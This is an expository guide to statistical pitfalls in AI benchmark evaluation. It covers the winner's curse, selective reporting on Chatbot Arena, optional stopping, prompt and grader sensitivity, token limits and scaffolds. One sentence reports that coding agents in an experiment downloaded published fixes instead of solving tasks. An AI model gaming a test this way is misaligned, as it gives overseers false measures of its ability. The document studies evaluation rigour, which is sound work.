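A generalized linear mixed model estimates the performance of each AI model and the difficulty of each item together. *Generalized* means that it can handle right-or-wrong answers, and *mixed* means that it treats the models and the items differently. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a comparison of human and AI reviews of scientific papers, writes out an equation of this kind. With AI models in place of reviewers and benchmark items in place of papers, it becomes

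ln(p/(1 − p)) = β + u

where p is the probability that a particular model answers a particular item correctly. This is the earlier latent-trait formula with a = 1, written so that β is the model's ability and u is higher for easier items. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is 0 when p is 50% and can take any value. The equation simply adds β and u, as the table shows.

| Item | Model with β = 1 | Model with β = 0 |
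|---|---|---|
| Easy (u = 1) | 88% | 73% |
| Hard (u = −1) | 50% | 27% |
| Very hard (u = −3) | 12% | 5% |

The evaluator starts with a record of which models answered which items correctly, and software finds the values that best fit that record. An item that almost every model misses gets a low u. If some models had answered only the harder items, the estimates of β would account for that.

The software estimates each β separately, but it assumes that the values of u come from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates the width of that distribution. This assumption lets the evaluator draw conclusions about items outside the benchmark. To get generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages a model's chance of success over the distribution. A model with β = 2 has an 88% chance of success on an item of average difficulty. If u has a standard deviation of 2, the model's generalized accuracy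 is only about 78%, because hard items lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to the 22 language models and got estimates of generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond that were similar to simple averages. According to NIST, the mixed model had the narrowest intervals, followed by averages over repeated runs and then the usual formula.

The item estimates also showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Such estimates can also help evaluators find faulty questions. In one of NIST's two sets of reasoning problems, answers to each question were more consistent than in the other, but results varied more between questions. An evaluator would do better to add questions to the first set and repeat runs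 on the second.

The mixed model's extra precision depends on its assumptions. In the study of reviewers, a paired comparison between the top-rated human and GPT-5.2 on factual correctness gave a p-value of 0.046, while the mixed model gave one below 0.001. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* attributes such differences to the mixed model's greater power. But the equation gives each paper a single u for all reviewers, so it does not allow for a reviewer who does unusually badly on certain papers. The simple equation also would not fit an AI model that is good at physics but poor at chemistry, and the estimated error could be too small unless the evaluator added a term for subject.

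### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is a Bayesian version of this approach, developed at the UK government's AI Security Institute. It uses the same log-odds scale but can add more levels, such as items within benchmarks and benchmarks within domains. Each group's estimate also uses data from related groups, so the estimate for a group with little data moves towards the average of the others. Luettgau and colleagues say this keeps estimates stable even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but the evaluator has to choose priors and check that the software has found a stable answer.

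One HiBayES example tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. A simple average over all the items would be about 78%, because most test reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall rate at about 65%, midway between the two domains. Which number is better depends on whether the claim is about this collection of items or about coding and reasoning as equally important skills.

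Another example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. HiBayES and ordinary t-tests both show that GPT-4o is better on one coding benchmark and one reading benchmark. With at least 1,000 items in each benchmark, the choice of method made little difference. The equations in these two examples use the number of correct answers in each domain or benchmark and have no term for individual items, so unlike NIST's approach, they do not estimate item difficulty or gain precision from pairing.

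Luettgau and colleagues also count two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is risky with little data. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, two models that each solve 5 of 10 items both have Bayesian intervals of about 23% to 77%, yet one model could easily be much better than the other. To show that two models are equivalent, an evaluator should decide in advance on the largest gap that would not matter, and then test enough items to rule out a larger one.

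## Count the runs and models from which the reported result was picked

The standard errors and tests so far assume that the developer had only one result to report. If the developer publishes the best of many results, the published score will usually be too high, because the run or model that scores highest tends to be lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The size of the overestimate depends on how many results the developer chose from.

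### The expected best of N scores

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 70%, and tests them on 500 items. Each score has a standard error of 2.05 percentage points. If the scores are independent and each has probability F(x) of falling below x, the highest of N scores falls below x with probability F(x)ᴺ, because all N must fall below it. For 20 normally distributed scores, the highest is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The developer can therefore expect the highest score to be 1.87 × 2.05 = 3.8 points too high, or about 73.8%.

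A single score above about 73.4% would be significantly higher than 70% at the 0.05 level. The chance that at least one of the 20 versions scores that high by luck is 64%, the same as for the investigator who tested 20 sets of data.

| Versions tested | Expected overstatement of the best score (points) | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 10% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 23% |
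| 10 | 3.2 | 40% |
| 20 | 3.8 | 64% |
| 50 | 4.6 | 92% |
| 100 | 5.1 | 99% |

The overstatement grows quickly at first and then slowly. Going from one version to five adds 2.4 points, while going from 50 to 100 adds 0.5. A benchmark with 2,000 items would halve the overstatement, but the chance of a false positive would stay the same, because the threshold for significance would also move closer to 70%.

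The same calculation applies to repeated runs of one model. The starting model in the AIME'24 re-tests averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. A developer who ran that model ten times and published the best run could expect to report about 36%. The apparent gain of 7.4 points would be almost as large as DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3, which came from comparing averages over ten runs.

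The figures in the table are probably too high for most real cases, because they treat the scores as independent. Versions of one model tend to fail the same items, so their scores on a shared benchmark are correlated. If every pair of scores has a correlation of r, the expected overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − r). In the earlier comparison of two models on 500 problems, r was 0.66. At that value, the overstatement for 20 equal versions falls from 3.8 points to 2.2, and the chance of a false positive falls from 64% to 26%.

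Real versions also differ in quality, so picking the top scorer tends to select a better-than-average version. Suppose the versions' true rates are spread around 70% with a standard deviation of 2.05 points, the same as the standard error of each score. The best of 20 independent scores would then be about 75.4% on average, but the version that got it would have a true rate of about 72.7%, so about half of its 5.4-point lead over the average version would be luck.

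### Correcting the p-value

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 versions, the developer would require a p-value of at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and the best version would need a score of about 75.8% instead of 73.4%. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 5%. This limit holds whatever the correlation between the scores, but the correction is stricter than necessary when the correlation is high. With r at 0.66, the chance of at least one false positive would be only about 2.5%, and the developer would miss more real improvements than the 5% limit requires.

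Sture Holm's variant of the Bonferroni correction gives the same guarantee and never yields fewer significant results. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/N, the next with 0.05/(N − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose four versions have p-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.20 against the same baseline. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0125 for all of them, so only the best version passes. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so three versions pass. Both methods apply the same threshold to the smallest p-value, so Holm's has no advantage for a developer who wants to publish only the best version.

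Both corrections require N, which published reports often leave out. A reader can still work out how many tests it would take to make a result non-significant. Under Bonferroni's correction, a p-value of 0.02 stops being significant if the developer ran just three tests, since 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, while a p-value of 0.00001 would still be significant after 5,000 tests.

Neither correction changes the score, which is still too high on average. The developer can get an unbiased score by testing the chosen version again on new items. Running it again on the same 500 items is not enough, because any advantage it had from items that happened to suit it will remain.

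Selection can also make a comparison too cautious. Suppose a developer picks the best of several models on a set of items, trains it further, and tests whether the update is better on the same items. The old model was picked for its high score, so that score is probably inflated and harder for the update to beat. Chen and Li proved in *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) that an exact paired test that reuses the old model's answers still wrongly approves an update at most 5% of the time, provided the developer fixed the method of updating before seeing those answers. Reuse also saves money, because 256 new answers give 256 paired comparisons, instead of the 128 they would give on fresh items, which both models would have to answer.

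The guarantee can fail if the developer uses the same scores to choose the update. In Chen and Li's main experiments, reuse also did not produce more accurate deployed models than a fresh test with the same budget. The result is still a good reason to check which side of a comparison was picked from several candidates. A developer who compares the best of 20 versions with one run of a rival's model biases the comparison in their own favour.

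### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. Users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into a score for each AI model. An AI model should win about 64% of votes against one that scores 100 points lower, and just over 51% against one that scores 10 points lower.

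*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test many model variants on Chatbot Arena and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models and made one public, which ranked second. Academic laboratories tested no private variants during the study period.

The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the same leaderboard. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had an error interval of roughly ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the 17-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors, and identical models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

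LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that these intervals overlap, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but selecting the best score exploits this noise. A company that submits the same model twice and publishes the higher score can expect to gain about 6 points without improving the model.

The larger disagreement is about how much a company could gain with many variants. One version of the researchers' paper gives two figures for the gain in their simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. These cannot both be right for the same simulation, since the gain should increase with the number of variants. The abstract published at NeurIPS gives no figure for the simulated gain.

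In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers argued that the simulation's result depended almost entirely on how much the simulated scores varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They also argued that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that a benchmark is supposed to help companies find their best model. When they simulated identical models using real Arena data, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

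The best score among 50 equally good variants should be about 2.25 standard errors too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points per score. The two Cohere scores had standard errors of about 11 points. With 27 equally good variants, the expected gain would be about 10 points at the organisers' noise level and about 21 points at the Cohere experiment's. Both are far below 100 points, but a gain of 21 points would have been enough to move a model past the four models ranked between the identical copies.

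The objection about real differences is partly right. If Meta's 27 variants differed in quality, the one it published was probably better than most of the others, and the part of its lead that came from better quality would last. The ranking could still mislead a reader who wanted to know which company generally makes better models. The researchers showed that a company with weaker models on average could overtake a rival by choosing among many variants while the rival submitted only one.

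New votes reduce the bias but don't remove it if the old votes still count, although LMArena also argued that it disappears as new users vote. Suppose a winning variant has 3,000 votes and its score is 11 points too high. If the final score is roughly an average over all votes, 2,000 new votes would reduce the inflation to 6.6 points, and 27,000 would reduce it to about 1 point. A score from the new votes alone would have no selection bias, because they didn't affect which variant was chosen.

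Fresh votes help only if they are about the same model. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the version of Llama 4 that came second was experimental and gave longer, more engaging answers than the version Meta released. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model.

The organisers have since changed their rules. They first promised that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, they would mark its score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, a rule included in LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 18 September 2025 the site introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model it had tested anonymously before release, however many variants the company had tried. The tag stays until the model has "enough"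 fresh votes.

Arena's policy in 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test multiple private variants and get the results privately. A company that wants a score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model and the release are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. These rules address much of the problem for any one model. They do not require a company to disclose how many variants it tested, so readers still cannot apply a correction that depends on that number.

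### The winner's curse on a public leaderboard

Selection can inflate the top of a leaderboard even if every developer submits only one model. The leaderboard itself picks the highest of many noisy scores, and readers then treat the winner's score as an ordinary estimate. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks. ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art", the usual term for a record score.)

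Their method is a bootstrap, which estimates luck by repeatedly resampling the data already collected. Their copy of the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, had 173 entries, each a model with its scaffold (the software around it). The computer draws 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats. It ranks all 173 entries on that sample and calculates the winner's luck as its score on the sample minus its score on the full benchmark. The computer repeats this 5,000 times and averages the results. Because small samples are noisier than the full benchmark, it then multiplies the average by √(268/500), or 0.73.

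An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time. If one of two equally good models happened to solve three more of the 500 tasks, an ordinary bootstrap would build that lucky lead into every sample and underestimate how often chance decides the order. The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws smaller samples, in which the noise is larger than such a lead, so equally good models change places more often, as they would if somebody built the benchmark again.

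On SWE-bench Verified, two entries shared first place with 79.2%. The bootstrap estimate is that their scores were 0.9 points too high, so the corrected score is 78.3%. This correction is much smaller than the 3.8 points for 20 equal and independent versions, even though there were 173 entries. It is smaller because all the entries attempted the same tasks, so their scores were correlated, and because most were too weak to have much chance of coming first.

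A correction of 0.9 points is still large compared with the gaps at the top of the leaderboard. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, with a median increase of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than the estimated inflation, so those increases alone were weak evidence that the new leaders were better than the models they overtook. The comparison is approximate because Xu and colleagues estimated the inflation for the leaders in early 2026, when the leaderboard had more entries than when most of those records were set.

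The same samples show how uncertain the ranking is. The top three entries came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the samples. For each entry, Xu and colleagues calculated a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of the samples, then grouped entries whose ranges had a rank in common into tiers. The leading tier contains 13 entries, or 29 if the ranges have to cover 99% of the samples. The benchmark cannot determine the order of entries within a tier at the chosen level of confidence, but they may well differ in ability.

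The correction lowered top scores more on small benchmarks. On a LiveBench test of following instructions, with 50 tasks and 81 models, the top score fell by 3.86 points and 19 models shared the leading tier. On WildBench, with 988 tasks, the top score fell by 0.09 points. The leading tier had more than one model on 12 of the 14 benchmarks.

Xu and colleagues checked the method by choosing a winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. In a simulation of a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each model's true rate, the correction reduced the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. But the typical error in a single winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction reduces the bias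 but not the ordinary sampling error.

The method assumes that tasks are independent draws from one population. That is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories. In a separate check, Xu and colleagues allowed results on tasks from the same repository to be correlated, and the estimate rose only from 1.12 points to 1.16. Both figures differ from 0.9 because the check used different settings. So the correction to the top score seems fairly reliable on this benchmark. Results on some others, such as a test of telephone customer service, were more sensitive to the assumption.

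A more serious limit is that the bootstrap can use only the entries on the leaderboard. If each of the 173 entries was the best of several private attempts, the inflation is larger than 0.9 points, and resampling cannot measure how much larger. The same is true if developers searched for the best prompt on the benchmark's own items. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate correction for this second problem.

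### Stopping when the result looks good

A developer can also select a result by choosing when to stop testing, which statisticians call optional stopping. Suppose two models are equally good, and the developer compares them on a batch of new items, runs a significance test, and adds another batch and tests again if the result is not significant. With two-sided tests at the 0.05 level and batches of equal size, the chance of a false positive is 14% if the developer is willing to test up to five times, 19% for up to ten times and 25% for up to twenty.

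Twenty looks at the data are less likely to produce a false positive than twenty separate experiments, which would produce at least one 64% of the time. This is because each look includes all the data from the looks before it, so the results are highly correlated. But the chance of a false positive still rises toward 100% as the number of looks grows. In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, Mayo quotes the Bayesian statisticians Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage, who observed in 1963 that an experimenter who never gives up will eventually reject any precise null hypothesis, even a true one.

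The developer can prevent this by fixing the number of items beforehand, or by planning when to look at the results and using a stricter significance threshold at each look. With five equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 0.016 at each keeps the overall error rate at 5%. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.01 would also work, but it is stricter than necessary because the looks are correlated, and this makes real differences harder to detect.

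Arena's rules prevent some optional stopping. Once Arena starts testing a publicly available model, the company cannot pause or end the test, and Arena publishes the score when the test is complete. But a company can withdraw an unreleased model at any point, so it can abandon a variant that starts badly.

### Whether unreported looks change the evidence

The Bayesians who deny that selection affects the evidence also deny that a researcher's plan for when to stop affects it. Suppose a model solves 9 of 12 new tasks, and two evaluators want to know whether its true success rate is above 50%. One had planned to use exactly 12 tasks, and the other had planned to continue until the model failed three times, which happened on the twelfth task. From the same data, the first evaluator gets a p-value of 0.073 and the second gets 0.033, so only the second result is significant at the conventional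 0.05 threshold.

According to the likelihood principle, the two evaluators have the same evidence about the true rate p and should reach the same conclusion. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true, and under either plan the likelihood of p is proportional to p⁹(1 − p)³. The p-values differ because they also depend on results that could have happened but did not, such as the model failing for the third time on the twentieth task. Edwards, Lindman and Savage accepted the principle, and so concluded that data from an experiment with optional stopping mean exactly what they would have meant if the experimenter had planned that sample size from the start.

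Mayo again replies that a significant difference is no sign of a real one if the experimenter was certain to find it sooner or later. This problem cannot be seen from the likelihoods alone. Someone who stops as soon as the result is 1.96 standard errors from the null can always report that the data favour the observed rate over the null by a factor of 6.8. Mayo adds that researchers can search for impressive Bayes factors (the Bayesian counterpart of likelihood ratios) just as they search for small p-values, and that Bayesians who ignore error rates have no direct grounds to object.

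The factor of 6.8 is easy to get because the experimenter chose the rival hypothesis after seeing the data. Optional stopping does much less harm if the rival is fixed beforehand, or is an average over possible rates with weights fixed beforehand. When the null is true, the chance that the data will ever favour such a rival by a factor of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20, however often the experimenter looks. A Bayesian who sets a prior before seeing the data therefore has some protection against optional stopping, without adjusting for the number of looks. But that protection depends on the prior, and a developer could try several priors and report the one that gives the most flattering result.

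The case of the 20 versions is different, because the reader sees only part of the data. The likelihood principle applies to everything the reader has learned, including how the score came to be published. If the developer reveals that 73.8% was the best of 20 scores, the relevant likelihood is the probability that the highest of 20 scores would be 73.8%. For 20 equally good versions with independent scores, that probability is greatest when their true rate is about 70.3%, whereas someone who treated 73.8% as a single score would estimate 73.8%. A Bayesian can therefore correct for the selection by including it in the model, without accepting Mayo's account of evidence.

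If the developer publishes all 20 scores, a Bayesian can also estimate how much the versions really differ. In the earlier example, where real differences and errors were equally large, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, compared with 2.05 from error alone. The analysis would then move each score halfway towards the average, reducing a winning score of 75.4% to 72.7%. If the scores varied no more than error alone would predict, the analysis would move the winner almost all the way to the average. This works whether or not anyone picked out the winner, because the other 19 scores show how much luck to expect. Xu and colleagues included a method of this kind in their simulations. They note that such methods often assume a particular shape for the distribution of true rates, while their bootstrap does not.

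Mayo and the Bayesians would still disagree about the two evaluators with 12 tasks, but both would want to know how many versions the developer tested. If 73.8% was the highest score among five equally good versions, the best estimate of their true rate is about 71.7%. If it was the highest among 50, the estimate is about 69.5%. A Bayesian who does not know how many versions were tested has to set a prior for that number, so the conclusion will depend partly on a guess about how many scores the developer left out.

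## Check how the prompt, the scaffold and the grader were chosen

A score depends partly on the prompt, the scaffold and the grader, so a developer can report every run of every model and still have selected the result. If the developer adjusted any of these after looking at the answers, the nominal error rate may be too low. This can happen even if the developer computed only one score, in which case there are no discarded scores for a reader to ask about.

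### A single analysis that depended on the data

In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) imagine a researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether the questions are about health care or the military. If the pattern appears among men but not women, the researcher reasons that men are more ideological, tests the effect among men and gets a p-value below 0.05. If it had appeared only among women, the researcher could have reasoned that women are more sensitive to context and tested them. The researcher ran only one test, but several different chance patterns in the data could have led to a significant result. The forking paths are the other analyses the researcher would have run if the data had been different.

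The p-value depends on those analyses and also on results that did not occur, so Gelman (2016) argues in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that readers need to know more than how many analyses took place. In one study that Gelman and Loken discuss, the researchers looked at the data and then dropped two survey questions because American answers to them were unreliable. That decision may have been sensible, but the effect became significant only after they made it.

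The same thing can happen with a benchmark. Suppose two models each answer 70% of 500 questions correctly, but the program that extracts their answers misses 5% of the correct ones, so both score 66.5%. One model's developer, disappointed by the tie, reads that model's failures and repairs the program. Every repair is justified, and the score rises to 70%. The repairs don't help the other model, which writes its answers in a different format, and nobody reads its failures, so its score stays at 66.5%. If the models' results are as strongly correlated as in the earlier comparison, the p-value for this gap is about 0.04, although the models are equally good. Had the developer's model been ahead from the start, the developer might never have looked for errors.

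Gelman and Loken add that forking paths do little harm when real differences are large, samples are large and measurements are accurate. A 2-point lead could disappear after one reasonable change to the evaluation. The developer should therefore settle the details of the evaluation before seeing any answers, or apply every later fix to all the models.

### The choices behind a score

| Choice | How it can change a score |
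|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | The model may misread the task or answer in an unexpected format |
| Worked examples | They show the model a method and a format to copy |
| Answer extraction | A program may overlook a correct answer |
| Tool access | The model may look up the solution instead of working it out |
| Token limit | The model may run out of space before it answers |
| Retries | A second attempt turns some failures into successes |
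| Grader | People and AI graders may disagree about incomplete or oddly worded answers |
| Excluded items | The remaining items may be easier or harder |

Some of these choices can determine the result. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested AI coding agents on the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In early runs with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

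The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group, gives the kind of detail that readers should be able to find. It includes the prompt, tools and token limits, and the reasons for excluding 16 tasks that did not run reliably on Epoch AI's computers. Excluding those tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and in one check it changed GPT-5 Mini's score only from 59.9% to 59.8%. A larger change came in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits. Scores rose significantly, so it re-tested the most important models and stopped showing the older results by default. Anyone who compared an old score with a new one would have mistaken some of the upgrade's effect for progress in AI.

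### Prompt sensitivity and rigid graders

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that models' rankings could change with the prompt, and several other groups soon reported the same. In one example, numbering the options in multiple-choice questions instead of lettering them reversed the order of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. *POSIX* (2024) noted that developers' model cards and launch posts often contained no analysis of prompt sensitivity, and *ProSA* (2024) acknowledged that its findings could help people cherry-pick results.

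In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity to prompts comes from the grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts. The usual automatic grading method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and counts the most probable one as its answer. Under this method, Gemma-2's score on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemma-2 instead wrote its answers and another AI model judged whether they matched the correct ones, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

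Rankings also became more stable. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that every prompt puts the models in the same order. An AI judge is not always necessary. On MATH, the automatic grader could recognise equivalent expressions, and the correlation was already 0.96 without one.

This is good evidence that rigid grading exaggerated the problem, but it doesn't show that wording is harmless. On GPQA-Diamond, the correlation for the same four models was only 0.50 even with the AI judge. When people graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, 73% of all the questions got the same grade under all 12 prompts, but only 52% of those from GPQA-Diamond did. Many individual results changed with the wording, and the changes partly cancelled out in the total.

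A developer also gains less from searching for a favorable prompt when an AI judge grades the answers. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of scores across prompts was about 0.5 to 1.1 points for the four open models. By the earlier best-of-N calculation, choosing the best of 12 prompts would add roughly 0.8 to 1.7 points, which could still decide a close comparison.

### How SIREN separates choosing a prompt from scoring it

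Developers now use software to search for good prompts, which makes selection more systematic. SIREN, the correction proposed by Zhang and colleagues, starts after such a search. The developer freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes a set of questions that the search did not use. SIREN splits these questions at random into two halves, so that within a split it never uses the same question both to choose a prompt and to score it. It uses the first half to weight the prompts, giving higher weights to those with better scores, and then calculates the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half. It repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results.

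SIREN weights the prompts instead of choosing the best one because, when two prompts are nearly tied, a few questions can change which is best, and this makes the error hard to calculate. In a simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so as little as 89.8% of the time when the method chose one prompt, and at least 93.7% of the time when it used weights.

In the main experiments, a prompt's weight is proportional to eˢ, where s is its score as a fraction. A prompt that scores 40% gets only about 11% more weight than one that scores 30%, since e⁰·¹ is about 1.11. SIREN's estimate is therefore close to the shortlist's average score. It represents the average score for a user who picks a prompt from the list with a slight preference for better ones.

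Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the mathematics and law questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used 11 open models, four search budgets and two search methods (random search and a program called DSPy). The table compares the best prompt's score, which a developer would normally report, with SIREN's estimate. Both errors are relative to the value SIREN is meant to estimate. The last two columns show how often the best prompt's score and SIREN's estimate were each right about whether the prompts from the search were better than the default prompt.

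| Subject and search | Best prompt's error (points) | SIREN's error (points) | Best prompt right | SIREN right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

The winner's curse explains only a small part of these gaps. The best prompt on a list should do better than a weighted average of the list, even on new questions. In a later analysis, Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the fresh-data result it was supposed to predict. The best prompt's score was only 0.22 points too high on average, and SIREN's typical error was 0.24 points. In 165 of 176 cases, both methods were right about whether the search had helped.

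Selection can distort results much more under other conditions. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 equally good prompts on 500 questions, the best score was 4.29 points too high on average, and its 95% interval contained the true value only 49.3% of the time. Real shortlisted prompts differ in quality and tend to fail on the same questions, which probably explains much of the difference. Testing on fresh questions also doesn't measure how much the result would change if the developer ran the search again. Zhang and colleagues repeated one search on the law questions and got similar averages, but these were too uncertain to establish that they agreed to within a point.

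### How much search each claim permits

A developer who claims that a model can reach a certain score with some prompt may try any number of prompts, provided that the chosen prompt is then scored on new items. A prompt that did well by luck on the items used to choose it will probably do worse on the new ones, however many prompts the developer tried.

Suppose a developer tries 40 prompts on 200 items, and the best one scores 68%. On 500 fresh items, the same prompt scores 61%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 65%. The 7-point drop is not surprising. If the 40 prompts were equally good and their scores independent, the best score would overstate the prompt's accuracy by about 7.5 points on average, or by about 4 points if the scores had a correlation of 0.66. The developer can claim that the model reaches about 61% with this prompt, but should not use the 68% as an estimate of performance.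 If the developer revises the prompt in response to the 61% score, the next version will need to be tested on new items.

To support a claim about typical use, a developer needs to decide how to choose prompts before testing, because most users do not try 40 prompts and check the answers. The developer could collect a dozen prompts from users and report the average score. If that average is 55%, it is the score for ordinary use, and 61% is the score with a carefully chosen prompt.

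To claim that its model is better than a rival, the developer needs to use a fixed rule for both models or put equal effort into the search for each. Equal effort includes the number of candidates, the computing budget and the time people spend reading failures and repairing the grader. Suppose the developer's model scores 61% on the fresh items after a search, while the rival scores 58% with its default prompt. If the same search raises the rival to 63%, the developer has no evidence that its model is better, although it can still claim that the model can reach 61%.

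Willison points out that a SWE-bench leaderboard that uses the same system prompt for every model allows a fairer comparison but does not measure what better prompts or scaffolds could add. A shared scaffold can also suit some models more than others. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained to work in one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tests software repair, mostly runs Claude and GPT models in their developers' own scaffolds and reports a result for each combination of model, scaffold and effort setting. Those results support claims about whole systems, so readers cannot attribute differences between them to the model alone.

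*SWE-Bench Pro V2* also shows how to set a rule for retries. Its comparison of scaffolds allowed one retry for any attempt that ran out of time or crashed without passing, whatever the model or scaffold. The rule may still help models that often run out of time, but it prevented anyone from giving a favoured model extra attempts.

Developers also choose which of a rival's scores to use. The blogger msukhareva describes a release of DeepSeek V4 Flash that scored 82.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9 on the official leaderboard, where it ran in Claude Code, but 85.0 in DeepSeek's own comparison. DeepSeek's model is therefore ahead of Claude's leaderboard score but behind the score in DeepSeek's comparison.

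### Token limits that change the ranking

A rule can determine which model scores highest even when it is the same for every model. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) ran four models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and changed only the maximum number of tokens (pieces of text) that a model could write. They marked a problem wrong if the model ran out of tokens before answering.

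| Token limit | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% |
| 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 76.6% |
| 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Qwen-3 32B, 80.2% |
| 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen-3 32B, 91.7% |

The lead at 512 tokens is not significant, but the other three are. An evaluator who tested only at 256 tokens would have concluded that LLaMA-3.3 was clearly better than GPT-OSS, and one who tested only at 4,096 would have concluded the opposite. Each conclusion is correct for someone who has to work within the limit tested. But the first is misleading as a claim about which model is better at school mathematics, because the low limit cut off answers that GPT-OSS could otherwise have completed.

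Even 4,096 tokens was too few on harder benchmarks. Qwen-3 ran out of tokens on 59.7% of GPQA-Diamond questions, compared with 0.5% for LLaMA-3.3. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS came first overall at that limit, but Qwen-3 came first on the problems that all four models finished. We can't tell from that second result which model is better either, because those problems are probably easier than the rest.

One remedy is to raise the token limit until the scores stop changing. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising it from 256 to 1,024 corrected 197 of 512 answers and turned no correct answer into a wrong one. In another experiment in that paper, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 changed the result for only about 0.5% of 1,319 answers. But a limit that is ample for one model can cut off another. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that six models averaged between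 4,844 and 18,099 tokens when they had almost unlimited space.

### How much the scaffold matters

Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold changed the outcome on 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model changed the outcome on 26%. No scaffold was consistently best. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three models in several scaffolds. Two of them scored similarly in each, with gaps of 0.9 and 1.7 points between their best and worst scaffolds, but the third, Inkling, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%.

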